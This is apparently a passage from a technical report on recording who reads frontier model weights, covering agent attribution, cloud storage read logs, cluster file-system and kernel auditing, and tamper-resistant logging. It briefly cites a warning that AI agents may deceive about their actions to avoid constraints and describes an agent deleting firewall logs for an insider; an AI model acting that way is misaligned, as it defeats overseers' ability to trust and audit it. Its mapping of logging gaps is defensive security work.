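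It is awkward to record both a person and an agent with current tools. In the AWS feature described earlier, the source identity is a single piece of text of at most 64 characters. A lab could fit both names in, for example as "a.moreno+agent-5521", but only at the start of a session, because nobody can change the text later. If Moreno starts a session under her own name and then lets an agent take over, the log will contain only her name. A long chain of agents won't fit, so the lab would have to enter a reference number and keep the full chain in a separate log.

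The instruction matters because it separates Moreno's request, which was about maths scores, from the agent's decision to load 2 TB of weights. Two industry coalitions told NIST that they want logs to distinguish clearly between human intent and agent execution, according to Kotz's summary of their comments. The instruction should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent's own account of why it acted. In May 2026, six government cyber agencies from five countries warned that AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid constraints.

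*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) explains how someone without access can misuse an agent that has it. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's don't. Similarly, an employee who isn't allowed to read the weights could ask an evaluation agent to copy them somewhere. The storage log would show a trusted agent making a permitted read. In another scenario, the guidance describes "audit logs that appear legitimate" as a cause of slow detection. If the lab records who gave the instruction, it can find the employee afterwards, but it would be better to check the employee's permissions before the agent acts.

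A lab could ask the researcher to approve each read to establish who was responsible, but NIST's post warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. An approval in the log would then show that Moreno clicked a button, but not necessarily that she knew what the agent was about to do. Approvals are probably more useful if the lab saves them for rare events, such as a read of a full checkpoint.

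The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Reading the weights of an unreleased frontier model is a sensitive task, so a lab that lets agents do it goes against this advice.

The US still has no finished standard for what a record of a read should contain or how to tie it to a person. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out plans for a NIST project that would link actions to the agents that took them, and those agents to specific users. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026), one of its authors, said in a November talk, *Advancing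 Standards for Agent Identity*, that it had received over 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

In the meantime, labs can use existing standards. Booth and colleagues suggest several, including SPIFFE, which gives programs their own cryptographic identities, and OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access on their behalf. The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' credentials to expire within minutes, and reports that some organisations store credentials that last four months. Short lifetimes suit this kind of read. Moreno's job loaded the whole model in 100 seconds, so a 15-minute credential was more than enough.

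## How do cloud storage buckets record reads?

Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage can all record when someone reads a file in a bucket, but only if the customer turns this logging on. They record changes to a bucket's settings by default, so a lab can have months of logs for a bucket but no record of who downloaded files from it.

### Management logs and data logs

A management log records changes to settings, such as someone creating a bucket or changing who can open it. A data log records what people and programs do with the files inside, including reads. The defaults are much the same at all three providers:

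- Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, keeps 90 days of bucket-level actions automatically but no requests for individual files, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*.
- Google's customers can't turn off the management log. The data log, by contrast, is off until they enable it, as Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* explains.
- Azure collects its management log automatically. For reads, the customer has to create a "diagnostic setting" for each storage account, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*.

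If the example lab had never changed these defaults, it would have only the management log when it investigated the leaked March checkpoint in June. That log might show who created the bucket and who changed its permissions, but not who downloaded the checkpoint. Turning on the data log in June wouldn't create records of the reads from March.

CloudTrail does not log reads of objects in S3 buckets by default, which is easy to overlook. Tenable's security checklist item *Ensure that object-level logging for read events is enabled for S3 buckets* therefore recommends turning on read logging.

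A lab that has turned on read logging should still check what it covers. CloudTrail treats ordinary S3 buckets and S3 Express One Zone, a faster kind of storage, as separate types that the customer selects individually. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* describes how an administrator can exempt particular accounts from Google's data log. The exemption was presumably meant for cases such as test accounts that generate many log entries, but a lab should know which accounts are exempt.

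Azure customers who forgot to turn on the data log can still see how much data left each storage account, because Azure automatically measures this every minute. A 2 TB download would add to that total, but the total doesn't identify the reader or the file. It also includes transfers within Azure, so at a lab that loads its model 100 times a day, one more load wouldn't stand out.

### What the read logs contain

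Amazon offers two logs of S3 reads, and a customer can use both. CloudTrail data events focus on who made the request, including the account or role, the address it came from, and whether the person used multi-factor authentication. Server access logs are closer to a web server's log, with details such as the file's size and how long the request took.

| | S3: CloudTrail data events | S3: server access logs | Google Cloud: Data Access audit logs | Azure: StorageRead logs |
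|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | No | No | No |
| Usual delay | About 5 minutes | A few hours | Not stated | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Delivery guaranteed? | No | No | Not stated | No |
| Bytes sent | For some operations, including downloads | Yes | Check before relying on it | Yes |
| Charge | $0.10 per 100,000 records | Storage only, if delivered to a bucket | By volume, after a free allowance | By volume, plus storage |

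AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging actions on files. It's better than server access logs for detecting theft because its logs arrive sooner and identify the reader in more detail. But AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* notes that CloudTrail omits requests with invalid credentials, which server access logs include. CloudTrail does record requests from valid accounts that lack permission. A lab that wants a record of every failed attempt therefore needs both logs.

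Google's log can include up to four pieces of text that a program attaches to each request. Google's examples include a job, a user, a tracking ticket and a justification, which would put several of the fields from the Moreno example in the storage record. Because the program chooses the text, a reviewer should check it against the scheduler's log.

Google also removes the email address and network address from the record when a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console. It doesn't track reads of public files in this log. A lab can avoid the second problem by never making a weight bucket public, and the management log will show if someone makes one public.

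Azure records the caller's address, the file, the number of bytes and, if the caller signed in through Microsoft's identity system, an identifier for the account. Azure also lets programs use a shared key, but then reviewers can't tell from the log which individual read the file. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* recommends blocking shared keys for this reason.

Copying 2 TB over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, so CloudTrail or Azure records would usually start to arrive while the copy was still running. Microsoft gives 3 to 10 minutes as the usual delay for this type of Azure log. S3 server access logs would probably arrive after the copy had finished, so they are mainly useful for investigations.

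None of these logs is guaranteed to be complete. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says the server access log "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests", although AWS rarely loses records. CloudTrail also delivers logs on a best-effort basis, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*. Microsoft's *Resource logs in Azure Monitor* says small losses can still occur.

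A lab can measure for itself how late log records arrive and how many go missing by having a program read a harmless test file every few minutes and raise an alarm if the record doesn't arrive. The same test would also reveal if someone had switched the log off.

### One download, thousands of records

The Moreno example had one storage record for each of the model's 1,000 files. Real logs usually have several records for each large file, because programs fetch large files in pieces and each request generates its own record. Fetching in pieces lets a program download many pieces at once and repeat only one piece if a connection fails.

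If the program asks for 8 MB at a time, a 2 GB file takes 250 requests and the full 2 TB takes 250,000. No single record looks like someone copying a model. A reviewer, or more realistically a program, has to put the download back together:

1. Collect all the reads that belong to the same job or person.
2. Sort them by file, and by position within the file.
3. Merge any overlaps, so that repeated reads of the same bytes count once.
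4. Divide the number of different bytes by the size of the checkpoint.

Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* describes a field called downloadRange, which gives the positions of the first and last bytes of a partial request. The sample value covers about 4 MB.

Here is an invented example in which a connection drops partway through the second request:

| Request | Bytes requested | Bytes sent | New bytes |
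|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 7,999,999 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| 2 | 8,000,000 to 15,999,999 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 (repeat of 2) | 8,000,000 to 15,999,999 | 8,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Total | | 19,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

Without the byte positions, a reviewer can only add up the bytes sent and compare the total with the size of the file. That's enough to find most complete copies, but repeated reads inflate some of the totals. For example, the storage system might send 19 MB to a program that has only 16 MB of the file, because the program read some parts more than once.

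Grouping the records by machine or credential can split up a single download. Moreno's job ran on four machines, and if each fetched a quarter of the model, grouping by machine would show four partial reads. A copy that takes 27 minutes would need at least two of the lab's 15-minute credentials, so grouping by credential would split it too. Grouping by job number or researcher's name is better if the lab can get that information from the other logs.

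Having so many records makes the log more robust. If the provider lost 10 of the 250,000, the reviewer would still find 99.996% of the download. An alert should go off well below 100%, because one that waited for every record could fail to go off because of a single missing one.

A reasonable place to start is AWS's sample query, which adds up how many gigabytes each user downloaded from each bucket in a day. In November 2025, AWS (2025) also introduced summaries of data events over five-minute periods. AWS's *Aggregating data events* gives the top users and most common actions as examples of what they show. The summaries help a lab notice unusual activity sooner, but the lab still needs the individual records to work out how much of a checkpoint someone has.

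AWS launched automatic anomaly detection for data events in the same month. AWS (2025) gives a surge in deletions and a rise in errors as examples of anomalies. If a lab already loads the model 100 times a day, one stolen copy would raise that day's reads by only about 1%, so this tool probably wouldn't flag it.

### What 25 million records a day cost

Suppose the example lab loads its model from an S3 bucket 100 times a day in 8 MB requests, and each log record is about 1.5 KB. The table uses AWS's listed price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events.

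| | One load | One day (100 loads) | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 250,000 | 25 million | 9.1 billion |
| CloudTrail charge | $0.25 | $25 | About $9,100 |
| Size before compression | 375 MB | 37.5 GB | 13.7 TB |

Logging a complete read of the model costs 25 cents. Storage adds little because CloudTrail compresses its log files, which AWS says typically expand to between 5 and 10 times their stored size. A year of records would therefore take up 1.4 to 2.7 TB, roughly the size of one copy of the weights. AWS charges $0.023 per GB per month for long-term retention in its own log database. At that rate, keeping a year of records would cost at most about $63 a month.

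Faster searching and alerts cost more. If the lab sent the records directly to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, it would pay $0.75 per GB in delivery and intake charges, or about $26 a day instead of the $25. Five-minute summaries of all 25 million records would add $7.50 a day.

Cost is a poor reason for a frontier lab not to log reads of its weights. Even if the example lab spent $25,000 a year on the whole arrangement, that would be about 0.03% of the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4.

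The bill grows with the number of reads. A company that loaded the model 10,000 times a day, perhaps because all its inference servers fetched it directly from the bucket, would pay $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Fetching 64 MB at a time would cut this by seven-eighths and make downloads easier to reassemble.

Logging reads of training data is more likely to become expensive, since training jobs may read huge numbers of small files. CloudTrail lets customers choose which buckets and events to log, so a lab could leave out a bucket that holds only public text. But if someone later copied a checkpoint into that bucket, reads of it wouldn't be logged. Given the prices, it's safer to log every bucket by default and exclude only those that cost too much to log.

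Microsoft warns that its log search service, Log Analytics, can be expensive for storage accounts with very heavy traffic. It suggests sending the logs to ordinary storage if people will search them only occasionally. Ordinary storage would suit an investigation months later, but a lab that wants alerts within minutes needs at least some of the data in a faster system.

### Copies, snapshots and links

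People can also get a second copy of a checkpoint without downloading it, and the providers often log these actions under other names.

In a server-side copy, the provider copies a file from one bucket to another within its own network. Google logs this as two records, a read and a write. For one type of copy, the read record includes the destination bucket. Microsoft's monitoring guide lists copies as write operations, so a lab on Azure should turn on the write log as well as the read log. AWS's CloudTrail records copies as a separate event, CopyObject. Several of AWS's sample queries cover only downloads, uploads and deletions, so a lab that uses them to look for theft should add copies.

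Copies also generate far fewer records than downloads. One request can copy an entire 2 GB file, so copying the whole model takes about 1,000 requests instead of 250,000. An alert based on request counts would need a much lower threshold for copies, and it's simpler to measure how much of the checkpoint each account has copied.

Under a replication rule, the provider automatically copies new files, including new checkpoints, to another bucket. Creating the rule is a change of settings, so it appears in the management log. CloudTrail also has an event for the start of each replication, called InitiateReplication. A lab should send an alert when anyone creates or changes a replication rule on a weight bucket, especially if the destination belongs to another organisation.

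A snapshot preserves a file or disk as it was at one moment. Azure's guide lists file snapshots among the writes. A snapshot of a virtual machine's disk contains any weights stored on that disk, but taking one doesn't involve a bucket. The provider records it with other actions on virtual machines and disks, and the lab needs to monitor that log separately.

All three providers let customers create temporary links, which are web addresses with a built-in permission. Anyone who has the link can use it until it expires. On S3 and Google Cloud, the log lists the read under the account that signed the link, which may not belong to the person who used it. Azure's version, the shared access signature, contains no identity. Azure's log has only a hash of the signature, and Microsoft suggests customers keep their own list of who received each link. Google lets customers add the extra text described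 earlier to a link, so that every use includes, for example, a ticket number.

For weights, banning these links would be better than tracking them. A lab's jobs can instead use short-lived credentials, which do the same thing and identify the job.

### The log of decryption requests

Encryption can provide a second record of each read. Since January 2023 Amazon has encrypted every new file in S3 with keys that it manages itself, and customers don't get a log of when it uses those keys. A customer can choose to use a master key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) instead. Reading a file then works like this:

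1. A program asks S3 for the file.
2. S3 has encrypted the file with a data key, and stores that key in encrypted form next to the file. It asks KMS to decrypt the data key.
3. KMS checks that the program's account has permission to use the master key, and CloudTrail records the request.
4. S3 uses the data key to decrypt the file and sends it to the program.

CloudTrail classifies requests to KMS as management events, so it logs them by default, even when read logging is off. Each record includes the account and, in the basic setup, the file. If the example lab had encrypted its checkpoints with KMS but forgotten to log reads, it might still be able to work out who opened them in March.

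The lab can also check the two logs against each other. If KMS decrypted data keys for 1,000 files on Saturday night and the read log for that night is empty, something is wrong with the read log. The lab can put the master key in a separate AWS account under a different team, so that an administrator of the bucket can't change both logs.

Customers can unintentionally weaken this record. An optional S3 setting saves money by reusing keys across a bucket, which greatly reduces requests to KMS. The remaining records refer to the bucket, not to individual files. AWS also lets customers exclude KMS events from their logs to reduce volume. Both options make sense for ordinary data, but a lab shouldn't use either for weights.

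The other two providers' key logs are less useful for this purpose. Google Cloud records decryption requests in the data log, so this logging is also off by default. The requests come from Google's storage service, not from the reader's account. Azure uses the customer's key to protect a key for the whole storage account, so its key log doesn't have an entry for each file.

Even on S3, the key log doesn't show how many bytes the program received. It is also only partly independent of the read log, because both go through CloudTrail.

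### Reads by the provider's own staff

A cloud provider's engineers sometimes need access to customers' systems to fix a fault or answer a support request. A customer's read logs are designed to record reads by the customer's own users, so each provider handles access by its own staff separately.

Google offers Access Transparency, a log of what its staff do with a customer's data, including the time and the reason. Customers have to enable it, and it leaves out some cases, such as when the law forbids Google from telling the customer. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets the customer approve or reject an engineer's request for access, and records the decision. It doesn't apply to some emergencies or to legal demands. AWS puts more emphasis on designing its systems so that its staff can't reach the data. For example, AWS says that nobody, including its own employees, can extract an unencrypted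 master key from KMS.

These measures are useful, but they all depend on trusting the provider, which runs the storage and writes the log. A lab that wants its own evidence can keep the master key on hardware outside the provider's cloud, an option that AWS and Google both offer. The provider then has to contact the lab's hardware to decrypt a data key, and the lab can log those requests itself. The lab also has to keep the hardware running, because its jobs can't open the weights when the key is unavailable. The lab's log doesn't cover what happens after a job decrypts the weights and loads them onto the cluster.

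## How are reads recorded inside compute clusters?

Most cluster file systems can record when a program opens a weight file, but the record usually omits how much the program read and may identify the reader only by a machine and a number. Once the weights are in memory, file logs don't record further reads, so a lab has to rely on other records.

### Why clusters are harder than buckets

A program that reads from a bucket has to send the storage service a request, and the service can log it. On a cluster, programs open checkpoints as ordinary files, through the operating system of the machine they run on. On Lustre, a read works roughly like this:

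1. The program asks the operating system to open the file.
2. The Lustre software on that machine contacts the metadata server, which keeps track of file names, permissions and locations.
3. The machine fetches the contents directly from the storage servers, often from several at once.
4. The program closes the file, and the machine reports this to the metadata server.

The metadata server can record who opened which file, and the storage servers can record how much data they sent, but no single server has both records.

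Cluster operators also trust their machines more than a cloud provider trusts its customers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) explains that, on most of these file systems, the operating system of each connected machine enforces the access rules. A rogue machine that connects has complete control of all the data. Depending on how the cluster is set up, someone with administrator rights on one compute machine may have them on every machine. The user number in a file server's log normally comes from the machine that made the request, so it's only as reliable as that machine. NIST advises against connecting a file system to machines outside its security boundary unless the file system properly checks users' identities. Lustre can do this with Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network, but a lab has to set it up.

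The number of machines is another difficulty. If 1,000 machines each open all 1,000 files of the example lab's model, that's a million opens, perhaps within a minute.

### Lustre changelogs

Lustre's metadata server writes a built-in log called the changelog. The log mainly tracks changes, such as creating or renaming a file. It leaves out opens and refused opens unless an administrator turns on logging for them, according to Lustre's operations manual.

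Suppose the March model is on Lustre and Ana Moreno's evaluation job opens the first file. The changelog entry would contain roughly this:

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | OPEN | A program opened a file |
| Time | 13:53:01.208 | When it did so |
| File ID | 0x200000402:0x3:0x0 | march-final/part-0001 |
| User and group | 5217:300 | Moreno's numeric user ID and her team's group |
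| Client address | 10.4.0.101 | Machine gpu-101 |
| Mode | r-- | Opened for reading |

A reviewer has to translate the two numbers. Lustre can convert a file ID to a path, and it's best to do this soon, before someone deletes the file. The lab's identity system can convert 5217 to a name, as long as the lab never gives that number to anyone else. The Linux company SUSE warns against changing users' numbers because doing so makes old audit records hard to interpret.

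While a user has a file open, Lustre also doesn't log further opens of that file by the same user in the same mode. This stops a job from flooding the log by opening one file thousands of times. Moreno's job runs on four machines, but the log might list only one of them for each file.

Lustre's manual claims that merging doesn't significantly affect the audit information. That's reasonable if each researcher has their own user number. But if the evaluation team's jobs all run under one shared number, two people who test the March model at the same time may produce only one open entry per file. A lab that relies on changelogs should run each job under the number of the person who submitted it.

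Administrators can exempt groups of machines from the changelog. The manual suggests this for backup machines, which open huge numbers of files. But a backup machine may read every checkpoint the lab has, so the lab needs another record of what those machines do.

The changelog doesn't include the number of bytes read, but a separate Lustre feature, jobstats, can count them for each job. Each machine attaches the scheduler's job number to its requests, and the storage servers add up the bytes under that number. In this example, the totals would show that job 88213 read 2 TB, but not from which files. Jobstats is off by default, and Lustre discards a job's totals after 10 minutes of inactivity, so the lab has to collect them more often than that. The job number comes from the program's own settings, so a reviewer should check it against the scheduler's log.

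The storage company DDN tested the overhead of using changelogs as an audit log. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) reports that reading 10,000 files added 20,000 entries, one for each open and one for each close. The talk recommends allowing 125 bytes per entry. At that rate, a full load of the example lab's model adds 250 KB to the changelog, compared with 375 MB of logs for the same load from a bucket in 8 MB pieces. The changelog is smaller because it records two entries per file, however large the file is.

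Speed is more of a concern than space. Buisson found that the changelog file became the bottleneck when 32 machines pushed the metadata server to its limit, and suggests putting the changelog on a separate device or in memory for workloads that open and close many files. These tests are nine years old and used far fewer machines than a modern training cluster has, so a lab should run its own tests.

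The changelog is on the metadata server, so an administrator of an ordinary compute machine can't normally edit it. An administrator of the metadata server can clear old entries and change which events the changelog records. Lustre also routinely deletes an entry once every program registered to use the changelog has marked it as finished with. The lab therefore needs a program that copies entries elsewhere before Lustre deletes them.

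### IBM Storage Scale and other file systems

IBM Storage Scale, another widely used parallel file system, creates its access records on the machines that handle the file operations. According to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*, these records cover all access to a monitored file system, including access by administrators working directly on a machine. It writes the records to a protected area of the file system. The current log file accepts only additions, and when it's full, Storage Scale compresses it and locks it for a set period.

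IBM's records are easier to read than Lustre's because they include the file's full path and the machine's name, as *JSON attributes in file audit logging* shows. They also cover file opens and closes, but *File audit logging events' descriptions* lists no event for the number of bytes read. IBM calls the events "lightweight", though its introduction to the feature doesn't quantify how much they slow a cluster down.

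IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging*, which describes the feature before version 5.1.0, says that only Linux machines generate records, and that those running SUSE's enterprise version don't. Someone with administrator rights can also turn the feature off, although the locked files remain.

Faults have caused gaps too. In version 5.1.0, IBM (2021) fixed an error that had limited the log to events from the file system manager, the machine that coordinates the others. A lab that tested its logging only from the manager would have missed the error. The program that reads the test file every few minutes should therefore do so from every type of machine in the cluster.

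A later fault made machines crash while writing the audit log, and IBM (2024) advised disabling file audit logging as a workaround. An operator facing these crashes would probably do so. If the cluster holds weights, the lab should treat turning off the log as a security decision and start another log first, such as Linux's own.

Other vendors use the word "read" in different ways. WEKA sells storage for AI clusters, and according to its *Audit and forwarding management*, the "read" category in its audit log covers only listing the contents of a folder. A lab that wants to know who read a checkpoint has to choose "open" instead. Audit logging is off by default, and WEKA adds details such as the full path after the event, to avoid slowing programs down.

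HPE has a file system that logs reads of file contents but merges repeated reads into one entry. In an example from HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, a program reads one file three times in six minutes. If the merging interval is at least six minutes, the log records only the first read. This shows that someone read the file, but not how much of it they read.

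### Logs on the machine itself

A lab can also record file access on each compute machine, whatever storage the files are on. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has an audit system that records the events an administrator specifies, such as a program opening a file in the weights folder. According to SUSE, reviewers can search these records by details including the user, the file, the type of operation and whether it succeeded.

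One useful field is the audit ID, which Linux sets when a person logs in and keeps the same if they switch to another account, such as the administrator's. Jobs that a scheduler starts may not go through a login, so the lab has to check that they have an audit ID.

The audit system can record individual reads as well as opens, but this is rarely worthwhile for weights. Logging reads generates far more records, and it misses data that programs load by mapping the file into memory, as many do with weights. The kernel fetches mapped data as the program needs it, without a read request to log. Logging opens is a better choice because a program has to open a file before mapping it.

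eBPF is a more flexible option. It lets an administrator attach small programs to events inside the Linux kernel. A monitoring program could add up the bytes each job reads from each file and report only the totals. If a job reads the example lab's model in 250,000 pieces, the program would report 1,000 totals instead of 250,000 records. But someone has to write and maintain the program, and it has to count mapped files separately.

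There is little published evidence on how much overhead these tools add. Wilcox (2018), a university administrator writing on a security mailing list, recalled that Linux auditing added less than 5% to processor use on some of the busiest machines on campus, though these weren't training AI models. Wilcox also warned that auditing can add a lot of disk load on machines that already have trouble reading and writing fast enough. With eBPF, the overhead depends mostly on how often the attached program runs, so counting opens should add much less than counting reads.

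Both tools first store their records on the machine they monitor, where an administrator could change the rules or delete the records. Linux can lock its audit rules until the next restart, and the lab can send each record to another system immediately. Buisson lists having to combine records from every machine as a drawback of this kind of logging. The logging is still worth doing for weights because no other file logs cover a copy on a machine's own disk.

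| | Lustre changelogs | IBM Storage Scale | Linux audit | eBPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the record starts | Metadata server | Machine that handles the operation | Machine that runs the program | Machine that runs the program |
| Records opens? | Yes, if turned on | Yes, if turned on | Yes, with a rule | Yes, with a suitable program |
| Records bytes read? | No, but jobstats has totals per job | No | Possible, but rarely practical | Yes, with a suitable program |
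| Known cost | 125 bytes per entry; a bottleneck under heavy load | Not stated | Under 5% of processor use, by one account | Depends on the program |
| Who could alter it? | Administrator of the metadata server | An administrator can turn it off; full log files stay locked | Administrator of the machine | Administrator of the machine |

### Logging and speed

People who run large clusters are reluctant to slow them down. NIST notes that users may value security only as long as it doesn't significantly slow the system or impede research. It divides a cluster into four zones:

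- the access zone, where people log in and transfer data
- the management zone, which runs the scheduler and the cluster's settings
- the computing zone, where jobs run
- the data storage zone, which contains the parallel file systems

NIST has also adapted its general catalogue of security controls for these clusters. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) gives the management zone the highest priority for logging, followed by the access, data storage and computing zones. Under the draft, organisations that can tolerate the risk may log fewer events to protect performance, though cutting logs of administrators' actions may be riskier than cutting other logs. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) came out in May 2026 and adapts 60 controls.

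The draft's ranking puts reads of weights near the bottom because they take place in the data storage and computing zones. That makes sense for a university cluster with thousands of ordinary research files. An AI lab should make an exception for weights, since they are the most valuable thing on the cluster and logging reads of them takes little storage. If each load adds 250 KB to a Lustre changelog, 100 loads would add only 25 MB a day.

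As with buckets, logging reads of training data takes more storage and processing than logging reads of checkpoints. A job that opens 100 million small files would add about 25 GB of log entries and put a heavy load on the metadata server. Lustre lets an administrator choose which types of event to log but not which folders, so the simplest approach would be to keep checkpoints on a separate file system and log opens only there. IBM's log can be limited to selected parts of a file system.

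Some compute machines have no disk of their own. Guo and colleagues point out that these machines can't store log records locally if the central log service fails. A lab that uses them needs an alarm that goes off as soon as records stop arriving.

### After the first read

After a job reads a checkpoint, there may be copies of the weights in places that the file server's log doesn't cover.

Many clusters have fast storage inside the compute machines, which NIST calls a node-local burst buffer. The cluster can copy a checkpoint there from the parallel file system before a job starts. The file server then logs one read, perhaps under the caching service's account, and the job reads the local copy. Linux's audit system can record those local reads if its rules include the local folder. The operating system also keeps recently read files in spare memory, so a program may read a file again without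 the storage servers sending anything, and Jobstats wouldn't count the bytes in that repeat read.

Machines also pass weights to each other, because this is often faster than each reading them from storage. Suppose 50 groups of inference servers need the example lab's model. If the first group reads it and passes it to the other 49, the file server logs a single 2 TB read, but the groups now hold 100 TB of weights in total. The transfer may use direct memory access, in which one machine writes straight into another's memory. NIST warns that this can bypass the kernel and its protections. Linux's audit system and eBPF both work inside the kernel, so they may not record the transfer.

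The weights are loaded into the accelerators' memory, where file logs don't record reads. Some of the data may remain there after the job ends, so NIST recommends resetting GPUs (the most common type of accelerator) between jobs to remove it.

### What other records cover

The scheduler's log is the best starting point, because it shows which machines had the weights in memory, when, and for whose job. Under the draft by Guo and colleagues, users can reach only the compute machines the scheduler has assigned them. If a lab enforces this, only Moreno and the administrators could have reached the weights during Moreno's job. The log is less informative for an inference service that runs for months under a service account.

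Administrators can reach almost everything, so a lab needs a separate record of their sessions. The draft recommends an approved route into the management zone, such as a bastion host, a guarded machine that administrators must connect through. If the lab also uses one for its compute machines, it can record who connected to which machine and when. A reviewer can then compare each session with a maintenance request. This record is especially useful because it isn't stored on the machine where the administrator is working.

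Network flow records show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. They can cover weights that leave a machine's memory without anyone opening a file, though they don't show the contents of the transfer. If gpu-101 sent 500 GB to a machine outside the evaluation cluster, the transfer would appear in the flow records even though the file log had only Moreno's permitted read. NIST recommends separate physical networks for different purposes, which makes monitoring easier because each kind of traffic stays on its own network. The high-speed network between compute machines needs records from the network equipment itself, since its traffic may bypass the kernel. For large transfers into and out of the cluster, the draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic to avoid slowing them down.

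An accelerator with hardware attestation can produce a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, would combine attestation with encryption. The weights would arrive encrypted, only the accelerator could decrypt them, and the host machine would have no access to the accelerator's memory.

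Attestation could help create a log of reads. If the lab released a decryption key only to chips that passed attestation, it could record each release, much as Amazon's key service does for files in a bucket. The lab would then have a list of every chip that could decrypt the weights, including chips that received them from another machine.

Current hardware doesn't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on both the accelerator and a protected area of the machine's main processor, and that commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. They also warn that hardware security features take years to develop. For now, most labs will probably have to rely on scheduler, administrator and network records to track reads of weights in memory.

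### Which logs cover each stage

The table assumes that the lab has turned on all the listed logs. It leaves out records of administrator sessions, which are relevant at every stage.

| Stage | File system or bucket log | Log on the machine (Linux audit or eBPF) | Scheduler log | Network flow records | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job saves the checkpoint to the cluster | New files | New files | Job and owner | Amount sent | No |
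| Job reads it from the parallel file system | Opens; bytes per job with jobstats | Opens; bytes with eBPF | Job and owner | Amount sent | No |
| Lab copies it to a bucket | Opens on the cluster; writes in the bucket | Opens | Only if a job makes the copy | Amount sent | No |
| Job fetches it from the bucket | Reads, usually with bytes | Network connection; any file the job saves | Job and owner | Amount sent | No |
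| Job reads a copy on the machine's own disk | No | Opens; bytes with eBPF | Job and owner | No | No |
| One machine passes the weights to another | No | Not if the transfer bypasses the kernel | Jobs on both machines | Amount sent, if the network equipment records it | No |
| Weights stay in accelerator memory | No | No | Job and owner | No | Chip's identity and software |
| Weights leave the cluster from memory | No | Perhaps the network connection | Job on the sending machine | Amount sent and destination | No |

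## How are the logs protected from alteration, and how long are they kept?

The people who can read a lab's model weights can often change its logs too. An administrator of the example lab's file system can open any checkpoint, clear old changelog entries and choose which events Lustre records. If she copies the March checkpoint on a Saturday night, she can delete the evidence before Monday. The lab can make this much harder by sending the records somewhere she can't control, and it can use cryptography to expose later changes. It also has to keep the records for a long time, because a theft may go undiscovered for a year or more.

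### Keeping administrators away from the log

Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can do all of it alone. The people who run the lab's storage and cluster would have no access to the log system, and the people who run the log system wouldn't be able to open the weights. Stealing a checkpoint and erasing the evidence would then take two people. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, from several governments' cyber agencies, similarly recommends limiting who can change or delete logs, storing them on a separate network and keeping backups, according to a summary by the security company Blumira, *NSA best practices for event logging threat detection*.

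This is difficult at a small lab, where the same few engineers may run everything. Even a large company usually has someone who controls its whole cloud account, including the log storage.

Write-once storage also helps against those people. It accepts new files but doesn't let anyone change or delete them until a date the owner sets in advance. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a paper by Schneier and Kelsey from the late 1990s, gives writable CDs and paper printouts as examples. It mentions that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose, since an intruder on the computer can't erase what has already been printed.

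Most write-once storage today uses ordinary disks, with software that prevents files from being changed or deleted. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has a strict mode in which not even the account's owner can delete a file before its retention period ends, although the owner can still destroy the files by closing the account. A software lock is weaker on a lab's own servers, because someone with full control of the software and physical access to the disks can get round it. In a cloud provider's data centre, only the provider's employees could have that control and access.

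A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The cluster can send records through it to a separate log network, but nobody on the cluster can use it to log in to that network and change the records. The example lab's 37.5 GB of records a day average about 3.5 megabits per second, so even a slow link would be enough.

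The drawback is that the log network can't request another copy of a lost record. The cluster can send each record twice to reduce losses, and number the records so that a reviewer can spot any that are still missing. Reviewers also have to work on the log network unless the lab builds another route out for alerts.

### Hash chains

A lab can also arrange its records so that a later change is easy to detect. This uses the same kind of hash that identifies a checkpoint. In a hash chain, the hash for each record also covers the hash before it:

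- H₀ = a fixed starting value
- Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

Rᵢ is record number i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

The four records below and their hashes are invented. Real hashes are much longer, usually 64 characters. The administrator edits the second record to replace her own account, k.berg, with a colleague's.

| i | Original record | Original Hᵢ | Hᵢ after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
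| 1 | 21:58, a.moreno read march-final | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 22:41, k.berg read march-final | b90a | 42d7 |
| 3 | 23:05, backup-svc read feb-final | e315 | 9f08 |
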